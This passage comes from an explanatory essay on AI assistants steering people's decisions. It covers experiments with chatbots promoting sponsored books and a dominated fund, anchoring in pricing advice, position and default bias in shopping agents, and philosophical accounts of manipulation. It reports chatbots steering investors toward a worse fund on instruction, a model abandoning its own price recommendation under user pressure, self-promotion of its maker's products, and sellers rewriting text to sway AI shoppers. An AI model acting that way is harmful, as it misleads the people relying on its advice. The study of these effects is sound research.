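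After participants learned which books were sponsored, they got the same offer again, and the share of the active persuasion group who kept their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Of the about 152 people who had kept their book the first time, 26 (about one in six) now took the money, while five who had taken the money now kept their book. The share also fell by 3.2 points in the group where the chatbot had only placed sponsored books first. Some people may therefore have been reacting to learning that a chatbot had favoured certain products, whether or not it had argued for them.

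None of this shows that the steering harmed readers much. Each sponsored book was picked at random from the five closest matches, so someone who took it probably got one nearly as suitable as the book they would otherwise have chosen. A choice that includes a dominated option is a better test of harm.

### A fund that was worse in every market

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants such a choice between two fictional index funds. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into a fund. They then chose between Provider A and Provider B, which tracked the same index but charged different fees. A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, while B took 6 units and 3%.

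In both funds, the final value is:

final value = (contribution − order commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth

"Growth" here means what one unit invested in every period would be worth at the end. It is the same for both funds because they follow the same index. For someone who contributes 100 units per period, the rest of the formula gives:

Provider A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

Provider B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

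B is therefore better whatever the market does. If the index rises in all six periods, growth is about 16.6 and the investor ends up with 1,512 units from B or 1,479 from A. If it falls in all six, growth is about 4.2 and the amounts are 385 and 376. For someone who contributes only 50 units, A is better, with 43.68 against 42.68 for B. The funds are equal at about 66.7 units, so A is better for people who contribute 66 or less and B for everyone else. Participants fixed their contribution before they saw the exact fees, so each then chose between a better fund and a dominated one.

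The fees look like a trade-off to anyone who doesn't do this calculation, and many people didn't. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who contributed at least 67 units chose correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with only 28.1% for those who contributed less. Many people probably just chose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which is the better choice for large contributions but not for small ones.

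Other participants had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini before choosing. The researchers gave the chatbot information about the fees and the person's contribution and told it to promote one of the two funds, which they picked at random, but gave it no arguments to use. In an earlier test with a neutral request, the same model identified the better fund 99% of the time, so its recommendations of the worse fund came from the instruction, not from bad arithmetic.

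When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by 23.6 percentage points, to 87.2%, which removed about two thirds of the mistakes people made on their own. When it promoted the dominated fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points, to 34.4%. The net effect was the same as if nearly half of the people who would have chosen correctly had switched to the wrong fund. Most conversations were short, and investors most often sent only one message.

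The chatbot misled even people who did well without advice. Among those who contributed at least 67 units, who also scored higher on financial literacy, the share choosing correctly fell from 87.7% without advice to about 48% when the chatbot promoted the wrong fund. Among those who contributed less, the share choosing correctly rose from 28.1% without advice to between 74% and 86% when the chatbot promoted the right fund, depending on the version of the chatbot.

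A chatbot can argue for the dominated fund without saying anything false. To someone contributing 100 units, it could point out that A charges 2 units per purchase while B charges three times as much, and not mention the 9%. This is persuasion by argument rather than anchoring, because the numbers are facts about the fees and investors aren't adjusting an estimate toward them. Ordering can't explain the shifts either, because the experiment randomized which fund the chatbot promoted. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot's reasons from that of its recommendation alone. Some people may have ignored the explanation and followed a seemingly neutral adviser, which would have been reasonable given what they knew.

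Choosing the wrong fund could also never cost participants more than about 13p, at 400 units to the pound, so they had little reason to check the chatbot's reasoning. Someone who contributes 100 units and picks the worse fund loses about 2% of the final amount, which would be more than £4,000 on a real pension pot of £200,000. People might check more carefully with that much at risk, though real fees are also harder to compare than those in the study.

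### The bank's interest and paid human advisers

Greubel and colleagues expected people to be warier of a chatbot that served somebody else's interests. In a second version, they presented the chatbot as belonging to the investor's bank, and another participant played the bank. That participant received £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund, and investors knew the bank could earn a bonus depending on their choice. The researchers also compared the chatbot with human advisers, who earned the same £2.50 if a client chose the fund the adviser had to promote.

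| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence, whether the chatbot promoted the better or the worse fund. When it promoted the worse fund, the estimates are consistent with disclosure raising the share of correct choices by up to about 9 percentage points or lowering it by up to 7. The disclosure was also vague: investors learned that the bank might profit from their choice, but not which fund it profited from or how much it would earn, so they couldn't adjust their view of either fund. They could have distrusted the advice altogether and worked out the fees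 themselves, but the fees were confusing, which was why the chatbot was there.

The e-book labels identified the sponsored products, and they had no reliable effect either. So vagueness probably doesn't fully explain why the bank's disclosure didn't work reliably. Both kinds of disclosure reveal a motive but leave people to find the weak point in the argument. In the fund experiment, people who needed advice would probably have struggled to do that.

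Lay advisers moved people in both directions, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot produced 9.9 points more correct choices when it promoted the better fund and 13.6 points fewer when it promoted the worse one. The comparison with people who worked as financial advisers is much less clear, partly because they advised only 200 investors, and it does not show that AI outsells a motivated professional. When both promoted the worse fund, the professionals' results were close to the two chatbots' pooled results, and the difference was not statistically significant. When both promoted the better fund, the chatbots were 6.4 points ahead, but this difference was only weakly significant.

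The reason the chatbot beat the lay advisers is also uncertain. Investors sent both about the same number of messages, and the types of argument the advisers and chatbot used did not account for the difference. Greubel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to rate each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, and adjusting for these scores shrank the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2. GPT-5 mini was rating its own writing, which could have biased the scores, but a different company's model gave similar results. Investors also knew whether their adviser was a person or an AI, so some of the advantage may come from a belief that computers are good with fees.

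People who got bad advice from the neutral chatbot were fairly satisfied with it, rating it 3.75 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.08 among those it had steered to the better fund. The difference is statistically significant, but it is so small that individual investors could tell little about the quality of the advice from how satisfied they felt.

Greubel and colleagues also cite experiments by Sabour and colleagues (2025) and Akbulut and colleagues (2026) in which models affected people's judgements and consequential decisions when instructed to influence them. All of these results concern what a model can do when told to influence people, which is different from what an ordinary assistant does.

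### Which products people see, and what they read about them

The shopping experiment in *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) gave each participant one of four tools: standard online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. The 265 participants each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend.

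People who used the assistants spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at more than a euro on average. The clothes people bought with AI help had no better Amazon ratings, and Zac and Gal conclude that the assistants raised spending without improving value. People who used the assistants also reported less trust and found the task harder, so greater trust or enjoyment doesn't explain the extra spending.

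The conclusion about value depends on how well ratings measure quality. Buyers may judge a €9 shirt more leniently than a €14 one, and someone who rates a shirt in the first week can't know how long it will last. A shopper who pays a little more for a brand she likes hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The experiment was also small, with about 66 people per group. It would be useful to know how much of the increase remained with the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

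Zac and Gal propose two explanations for the extra spending. The first is that the assistants tended to show established brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's search tends to favour items that sell well. The second is that the assistants described products differently. The customised version used slightly warmer and more positive language, and in one conversation it asked a shopper looking for a black T-shirt, "why not invest just a bit more".

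These explanations are easy to confuse because both end with a more expensive shirt. Suppose a search page shows shirts at €9, €10 and €11, and an assistant shows others at €11, €12 and €13. Someone who always buys the middle one spends €2 more with the assistant, even if it adds no comment. If both instead show the shirts at €9, €10 and €11, and the assistant remarks that the €11 one should last longer, the same person spends €1 more if she takes that advice. It would be anchoring if the assistant mentioned a €30 shirt that she couldn't buy, and that price made €13 feel cheap.

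In the clothing experiment, the assistants could change both the selection of products and the wording. Zac and Gal found signs of both, but comparing total spending between the groups can't show how much each contributed. Separating them would require comparing groups that saw the same products with different descriptions, and groups that saw different products with equally neutral descriptions. The e-book experiment made the first comparison. Its search tool picked the books and its computer picked the sponsored one at random, so the persuasive chatbot couldn't choose either. An assistant that can also leave out the strongest competitor has a further advantage that the e-book figures don't include.

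UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes another experiment, in which Abeer Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or LLM summaries of the same reviews. The models had not been told to sell the products. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original.

A typical summary would not produce that gap of 32 percentage points, because the researchers deliberately picked examples in which the summary had changed the framing drastically, such as from negative to positive. The sentiment changed in 26.5% of all the summaries they examined. Participants also only said what they would buy, without spending any money. Someone who reads a favourable summary of an unfavourable review has been misinformed, and wanting the product is a sensible response. So the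 result shows the danger of inaccurate summaries more than a bias in shoppers.

### Preset choices

In the e-book experiment, choosing the first book took as many clicks as choosing the fifth. The first book therefore had none of the advantage that a default gets from people who do nothing, which may be one reason its position mattered so little. An assistant that puts one book in the basket and asks the user to confirm is making that book the default, not just listing it first.

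None of the experiments above varied only a preset value. Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment came closer by comparing two ways of presenting GPT-4's labels, and highlighting them in advance raised agreement more than only listing them did. In a cleaner test, an assistant could show everyone the same three savings rates, in the same order and with the same explanation, and tick one at random.

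The pension evidence suggests that the ticked box could have a large effect, but much of a pension default's effect comes from employees who aren't thinking about their pension. Ines is paying attention, because she has just asked an assistant how much to save. The ticked box might influence her less now than in a year, when the assistant renews her contribution automatically and sends her a notification that she doesn't open.

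## Where do an assistant's numbers and defaults come from?

When an assistant suggests 6% to Ines, she can't tell from the number alone where it came from. It may reflect patterns in the assistant's training text, something she typed, web pages the assistant read before answering, or instructions from the company that deployed it.

### Habits from the training data

A model learns from existing text, much of which describes what people already do. This may be why LLMs' answers tend to favour the status quo. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 LLMs with nearly 55,000 prompts about car purchases, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When researchers asked whether to proceed with a plan, 70% of the answers were yes if the plan was already in place, compared with 34% if it was new.

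A sensible adviser might also lean toward an existing plan, because cancelling it has drawbacks and somebody presumably had reasons for adopting it. It is hard to say whether that justifies a gap of 36 percentage points. A general tendency to answer "no" can't explain the gap, since it would lower both figures. Models do seem to have such a tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that leaned toward "no" even when the question was logically equivalent to one where "yes" was the better answer. They also endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than people did. The Waterloo result was clearest for policy questions, so 70% and 34% are probably a poor guide to how models answer everyday questions, such as what to have for dinner.

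The models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people already buy them. One possible reason is that the training text is older than the current market. Another is that the models always recommend the most popular type of car, so if 20% of buyers in a country choose electric cars and most others choose petrol, every user there is told to buy petrol. The second explanation can't apply to Norway, where electric cars dominate new sales.

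Models also favour brands that appear often in their training data. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands 100% of the time, but a competitor could end this dominance with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher. The preference therefore works much like a tie-breaker, and a shopper who knew nothing else might reasonably choose the same way. It matters most for new brands that have no ratings yet.

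A model may favour some brands, including its own maker's. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) compared models' rankings of AI products with benchmark results. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high, equivalent to moving them up one place in every fifth ranking.

### How a user's guess returns as advice

People often include a number in their question, and the assistant can anchor on it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, measured this with more than 350,000 recommendations from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a pricing strategist and recommended a price for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97.

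In some prompts, the researchers added a sentence saying that a source, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a particular price. In others, they let the model answer first, then asked if it was sure and gave the suggestion. The table shows the results averaged across seven sources. Where the two models received different suggested prices, Claude's comes first.

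| Suggested price | Claude's average shift when it came first | GPT's average shift when it came first | Claude adopted it exactly after one challenge | GPT adopted it exactly after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 | 0% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
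| $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 12.6% | 0% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0% | 0% |

When a moderate suggestion came first, Claude moved about 45% of the way toward it, whether it was high or low. GPT moved about 45% of the way toward the low suggestion of $47 and 88% of the way toward the high suggestion of $70. Across these two prices, the anchoring index is 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT.

Some of this movement may be reasonable, because the T-shirt has no correct price and a colleague's suggestion is relevant information. Claude lowered its price by $7.92 when McKinsey suggested $52 and by $2.66 when an intern did, and a careful human adviser might weigh the two suggestions in roughly the same way. Some of the movement also isn't anchoring. When an intern suggested $58 to GPT, its average price rose from about $57 to $63, past the suggestion. The model may have treated an intern's price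 as too cautious, but the experiment can't show that.

Claude's response to a challenge is harder to defend. In one conversation, it recommended $48 and called it a competitive launch price. When the user asked if it was sure and said that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and explained that the shirt belonged in the luxury tier. After up to five challenges, Claude had adopted a suggested $160 in 83.4% of conversations and a suggested $10 in 13.0%. The product description may explain the difference, because it listed luxury T-shirts at $100 to $180, which Claude could use to justify $160, but contained nothing to justify selling below cost at $10.

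Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that asking "Are you sure?" is often enough to overturn Claude's recommendation. However, every challenge also repeated the suggested price and its source, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the question alone. The result also may not apply to all models. Gemini 3 Flash hardly reacted to the suggestions, but the researchers left it out of the main study because its answers were unreliable.

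For a user, the danger is that the number looks independent when it comes back. Suppose Ines writes that she is thinking of saving 6%, and the assistant would have recommended 10% if she hadn't said so. If it moves 45% of the way toward her guess, it recommends 8.2%. She then goes halfway from 6% to 8.2% and settles on 7.1%. Had she kept her guess to herself, she would have gone halfway to 10% and settled on 8%. In general:

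final choice = guess + *w* × (1 − *c*) × (assistant's own estimate − guess)

*w* is the weight Ines gives to the advice, and *c* is the share of the distance to her guess that the assistant moves. She thinks she is giving the assistant's judgement a weight of 0.5, but its real weight is 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28. She may also feel more confident than she should, because her guess and the advice seem to differ by 2.2 points instead of 4. If she then asks whether the assistant is sure and mentions 6% again, a model like Claude Haiku might well agree to 6% and give her new reasons.

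The loop can also include other people. If Ines were a manager setting a price, she might put the assistant's figure in a memo, and a colleague might paste it into another chat as the result of "a previous analysis". With that label, a suggestion of $78 raised Claude's price by $8.53, compared with $4.58 when the prompt said it came from an LLM, so a number can gain influence when people forget its source. A similar process may explain why ChatGPT suggested modest donations to people who had mentioned their plans but gave away the whole £97 when it decided alone.

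### When models resist a number

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested six small models from the openly available Llama and Qwen families. The models answered 50 factual questions, such as how old Gandhi was when he died, by assigning probabilities to nine possible answers. Some questions began with a statement that a slot machine had stopped on a certain number.

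The more strongly a model favoured one answer beforehand, the less the slot machine's number shifted its answer. Whether the favoured answer was right made no detectable difference. High numbers had more effect than low ones. If larger models behave similarly, suggested numbers will shift assistants' answers most on questions without a settled answer, which include most questions about prices, salaries and savings rates.

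A follow-up study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), traced the effect to particular connections inside four of these models. High and low anchors acted through nearly the same parts of each model. When the researchers restored selected connections to the values they had without the anchor, the model recovered most of its original preference for the right answer over the anchor.

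*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets did not reduce anchoring. A model that reasons for longer may find more arguments for the number in front of it, as Claude did for the $160 T-shirt. The paper also reports that asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five test questions, but anchoring increased in one model, DeepSeek-V3, and the overall result was not statistically significant.

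### The order of what the model reads

An assistant often chooses from a list before it writes one for the user. The best-known evidence that order affects its choice comes from old models. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 decided which of two sets of countries was more similar to a third. Across 5,447 prompts, they chose the first-listed set 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. Telling the models that order didn't matter made no significant difference. Averaging the answers to many differently arranged prompts almost completely removed the bias.

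Newer results are more mixed. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two persuaders. Twelve picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three preferred the second. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models spread their choices fairly evenly over a list of 48 songs. But when *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options, their choices clustered near the top, even when the researchers reversed the numbering.

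Position bias also seems to depend on how good the options are. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when they were worse. Reasoning reduces position bias more than it reduces anchoring. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced position bias in almost all the models tested.

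Models also don't order their own lists at random. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions rarely put the correct answer last, and put it first more often when the options had no letter labels. If assistants do the same with recommendations, the first option a user sees will often be the model's top choice, which the model may have chosen partly because it came first on a web page.

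### When an agent chooses for the user

Some assistants now act as agents that operate websites and buy things themselves, so a default on the page affects the agent before any person sees it. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online supermarket to choose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company.

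When the shop had preselected one product at random, agents kept it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high level of reasoning, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Reasoning changed Gemini 3.5 Flash the most, from 84% to 48%, which is close to chance. In another version, one product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction, and agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

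Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects agents' susceptibility without removing it. But giving more weight to a satisfaction rating and less to a ticked box could also be an improvement, because a rating is a reason to buy something and a ticked box is at best a weak one. The shopper in the experiment had also expressed no preferences, so keeping the default didn't conflict with any. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would keep a default that its user would dislike.

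Faster agents may be more susceptible to defaults. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three decision models, which pick an option without writing any text. These models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices and followed the satisfaction label in 75% to 96%. A shopping trip took about six seconds and cost around a tenth of a cent, which will make such models attractive for routine purchases.

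Accepting a default can also be a good strategy. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) describes tests based on a game in which players pay to uncover the contents of baskets and then choose one. When the game offered a default, it was the basket with the most prizes. People accepted it about 88% of the time and several models 99% to 100%, according to *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026). An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), reports that people's earnings rose from about 161 points to 175 with a default, and GPT-4o mini's from 143 to 180. The model did better than people because it accepted the default more readily. The same readiness was harmful when the game highlighted information that favoured a poor choice. People followed the highlighting 57% of the time,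 and most models 83% to 100%.

Rank also affects agents, though not always in the way it affects people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed three models eight products in two rows of four. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly preferred the first column, while Claude preferred the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much. An update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

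A strong preference between identical products does the buyer no harm, so it is more useful to know how much more an agent will pay for a product because it comes first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) estimates that being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to models that took price into account, 14% to GPT-4o mini, and over 80% to two models that mostly ignored price. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, when products were identical except that one was priced slightly lower, GPT-4.1 bought one of the more expensive ones about 9% of the time.

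These are older models, and *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) reports more reassuring results. In 7,000 shopping sessions with five LLMs, agents searched more widely than human shoppers, and a low rank reduced a product's chance of being inspected by less than it did with humans. Agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, but more reasoning reduced that problem. Reasoning costs money, though, and the user may not know how much the agent's operator has paid for.

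### Commissions, advertising and intent

Operators can have a financial interest in what their assistants suggest. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of shopping sites that charge sellers a share of the sale price. With a 10% fee, a site earns €3 from a €30 pair of headphones and €6 from a €60 pair, so it gains by showing the €60 pair first, as long as enough people still buy.

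AI companies are moving into the same position. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that people could buy products inside ChatGPT, as Allouah and colleagues note. Google followed in May 2026 with Universal Cart, a shopping hub for AI agents. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) criticises the hub. A company that handles the purchase can earn more from some recommendations than from others, but that isn't evidence that any company has let this influence what its assistant suggests.

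Models generally promote products when their instructions tell them to, as the e-book and index-fund experiments showed. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve LLMs. A short request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A deployer could also influence people through the questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers. An assistant that asks about sound quality but never about budget will tend to recommend the €60 headphones.

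Sellers who can't write an assistant's instructions can still influence it through the text it reads. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers, and a single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments. Chu and Hou found that made-up claims of clinical evidence could overcome the advantage of a famous skincare brand. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* reports that persuasive framing in comparison articles shifted the product rankings given by all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4.

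In these cases, somebody means to influence the choice. A preselected box on a website is often deliberate too, although its designer may have had human shoppers in mind. Position bias can arise without any such intention. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* attributes it partly to training data and partly to the structure of the models, in which additional layers make increasing use of the earlier parts of a text. A preference for existing policies can also arise unplanned, and Ines isn't trying to mislead herself when she mentions 6%. Self-promotion could be deliberate or come from training on a company's own marketing. It is harder to say whether a company means to influence users when it discovers a profitable bias and leaves it alone, and whether unintended influence can count as manipulation.

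Users can rarely tell from a recommendation alone which of these caused it. If an assistant keeps suggesting the €60 headphones, the cause could be a famous brand, the order of the search results or a commission. An investigator who can run the same model with and without the operator's instructions can separate the commission's effect from the other causes, as the researchers did in the index-fund experiment.

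## When does a suggested number become manipulation?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudging partly on the grounds that every choice has to be presented in some way, which they call its choice architecture. A list of savings rates has to start with one of them, and something has to happen when an employee leaves the contribution box alone. They argue that designers may as well help people choose well, while leaving everyone free to choose differently. Sunstein (2015) gives critics much the same answer in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, arguing that nudges leave human agency intact because they don't remove freedom of choice, and that people always exercise that agency within some choice architecture.

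The argument works better for lists than for numbers. Every list has a first item, but an assistant doesn't have to name a savings rate. It could ask Paul what he spends and what pension he wants, and let him propose one. It would still influence him. The economist Martino Banchio points out in an article for Bocconi University that assistants also steer people by the questions they ask and the order they ask them in.

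Critics can agree that some influence is unavoidable and still deny that this excuses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door so that the rival misses a job interview. Similarly, any number a user sees may influence them, but that doesn't entitle a provider to pick whichever number influences them most.

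Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 to the claim that people stay free to choose when they are nudged. They warned that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich, 2015). They argue that trying to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation is, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion. They are concerned with autonomy as well as freedom in the narrow sense. They also consider it paternalistic to exploit people's "psychological foibles", even for those people's own benefit (quoted in Collins, 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). Paul can type over the assistant's 12%, but that gives him little protection if seeing 12% has already changed the number he wants to type.

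A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre makes the same contrast with two ways of getting a friend to save more for retirement. You could show her what compound interest does, or you could change the default on her form and rely on her to leave it alone. On this view, explaining compound interest gives her a reason to save, while changing the default bypasses her reasoning.

Defining manipulation as any influence other than rational argument is too broad. Someone who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, but few people would call that manipulative. Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower definition.

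### Four definitions of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition would cover subliminal advertising if such advertising worked as people imagine. It also explains why people feel used when they discover that someone was steering them.

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to this definition. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip. Janice may know what he is doing, but it still seems manipulative. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a provider inflates a savings rate and Paul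 sees through it, the definition counts this only as a failed attempt, although the provider behaved just as it would have if Paul had believed the rate. Klenk worries that this would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulation as leading someone astray by moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. This definition doesn't require a lie, so it fits Iago in *Othello*, who convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely by drawing his attention to misleading evidence, such as a misplaced handkerchief. It also covers an adviser who truthfully mentions a fund's low purchase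 charge to distract from its high annual fee.

Noggle considers judging influence by objective ideals or by the target's own, but prefers the ideals the influencer has in mind for the target, by analogy with lying. People who say something false that they sincerely believe aren't lying, and similarly, advisers who sincerely recommend the wrong savings rate aren't manipulating anyone. Gillian Brock challenged this view with the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in the message. Noggle accepts that this advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, but allows that the advertising may be wrong for other reasons. By the same reasoning, a pension company's managers could avoid the charge of manipulation by convincing themselves that everybody needs to save more.

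Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, so manipulation is a matter of degree and doesn't require secrecy. This definition fits a pre-ticked box at the end of a long form, which is easy to see but works because people don't stop to think about it. Klenk objects that many innocent influences, such as wearing a suit to an interview, aren't meant to make anyone reflect. The word "sufficiently" also makes the definition depend heavily on a separate theory of how much reflection people are owed.

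Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it. Whether influence is manipulative therefore depends on why the influencer chose the method. Suppose a company finds that users accept its suggested savings rates more often when it explains them. If it adds the explanation only for that purpose, and would have used a cartoon if that had worked better, its influence is careless even if every word is true.

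Under that definition, many people manipulate others, including parents who get a toddler into a coat by making it a game, and most sellers. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat "manipulative" as meaning "wrong", and he suspects that manipulating small children is often fine. Calling something manipulative is therefore a weaker criticism from Klenk than from someone who uses the word to condemn.

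### Can a default give someone a reason?

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. He thinks these processes may be fast and unconscious without being unintelligent. He therefore disagrees with critics of nudges, who usually say that nudges bypass reasoning, and with defenders, who often agree but reply that reasoning gets bypassed anyway.

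Defaults are a good test because people often treat them as recommendations, as McKenzie and colleagues found. Levy's account seems right about an employee who keeps a 10% pension default because someone competent probably chose it. If a careful trustee did choose it, she is responding to real evidence, much as she would if the trustee had recommended 10% to her.

If 10% was only a programmer's placeholder, the evidence she relies on doesn't exist. If the company set 14% to earn more fees, it has given her false evidence. A dishonest default looks worse under Levy's argument than under the bypassing view, because if people read defaults as advice, setting one you don't believe in is close to lying. The friend with the altered form has a similar complaint, since she will probably assume that her employer chose the new rate.

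The argument also covers only part of what defaults and anchors do. An employee who never opens the form isn't weighing anyone's recommendation, and a number from a wheel of fortune gives nobody a reason to believe anything. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them, but warns that a designer who can count on this can use their reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends.

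### Seeing the influence and refusing it

Some philosophers ask what would make a nudge acceptable, whether or not it counts as manipulation. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes between two kinds of transparency. Type interference transparency means that people know a technique is being used, as they would if a government announced that it would fight obesity with subliminal images. Viewers still couldn't spot the picture of a happy carrot-eater hidden in a television programme. Token interference transparency means that people can recognise each use of the technique, as in a cafeteria that puts healthy food first, where anyone can see how the food is arranged.

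Bovens requires only that a watchful person could detect each nudge and the intention behind it, and complain if it went too far. He doesn't ask the cafeteria to put up a sign explaining the arrangement, because he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark". That may not be true in general, since *Transparent by choice*, a later study of digital defaults, reports that disclosing them increased compliance.

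An assistant's ticked box passes this test because Paul can see the tick, but an inflated number fails it. The provider might disclose in its terms of service that it sometimes adjusts suggestions to encourage saving. But when Paul sees 14% on the screen, he can't tell that the original estimate was 10%, however watchful he is, because he has nothing to compare it with. In this respect, the inflated number is more like the hidden carrot-eater than the fruit at the front of the counter. A researcher with hundreds of test accounts might detect the adjustment, but Bovens thinks ordinary people should be able to unmask a nudge for themselves.

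Yashar Saghai proposed a different test in 2013, which asks whether people could easily resist the influence if they wanted to. They must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, and the situation must not undermine those abilities. The same number can pass this test as a default but fail it as an anchor. If the assistant has filled in 14%, Paul can easily delete it. But if he deletes it as absurd and types 10% when he would otherwise have typed 6%, the anchor has still moved him, and he may feel that he has resisted it. Even warning him may not help, since warnings made no difference to anchoring in the replications by Röseler and co-authors.

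A nudge also doesn't have to be transparent to be easy to resist, as De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. For instance, someone who has firmly decided to contribute exactly what her employer will match can replace any suggested figure with that amount, even if she doesn't know where the suggestion came from.

### Four versions of the same advice

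Suppose that Paul would save 6% without advice and moves halfway toward any rate the assistant suggests. The provider's best estimate is that he should save 10%. His advice could come about in four ways:

- **Honest estimate:** the assistant suggests 10% and explains the calculation behind it.
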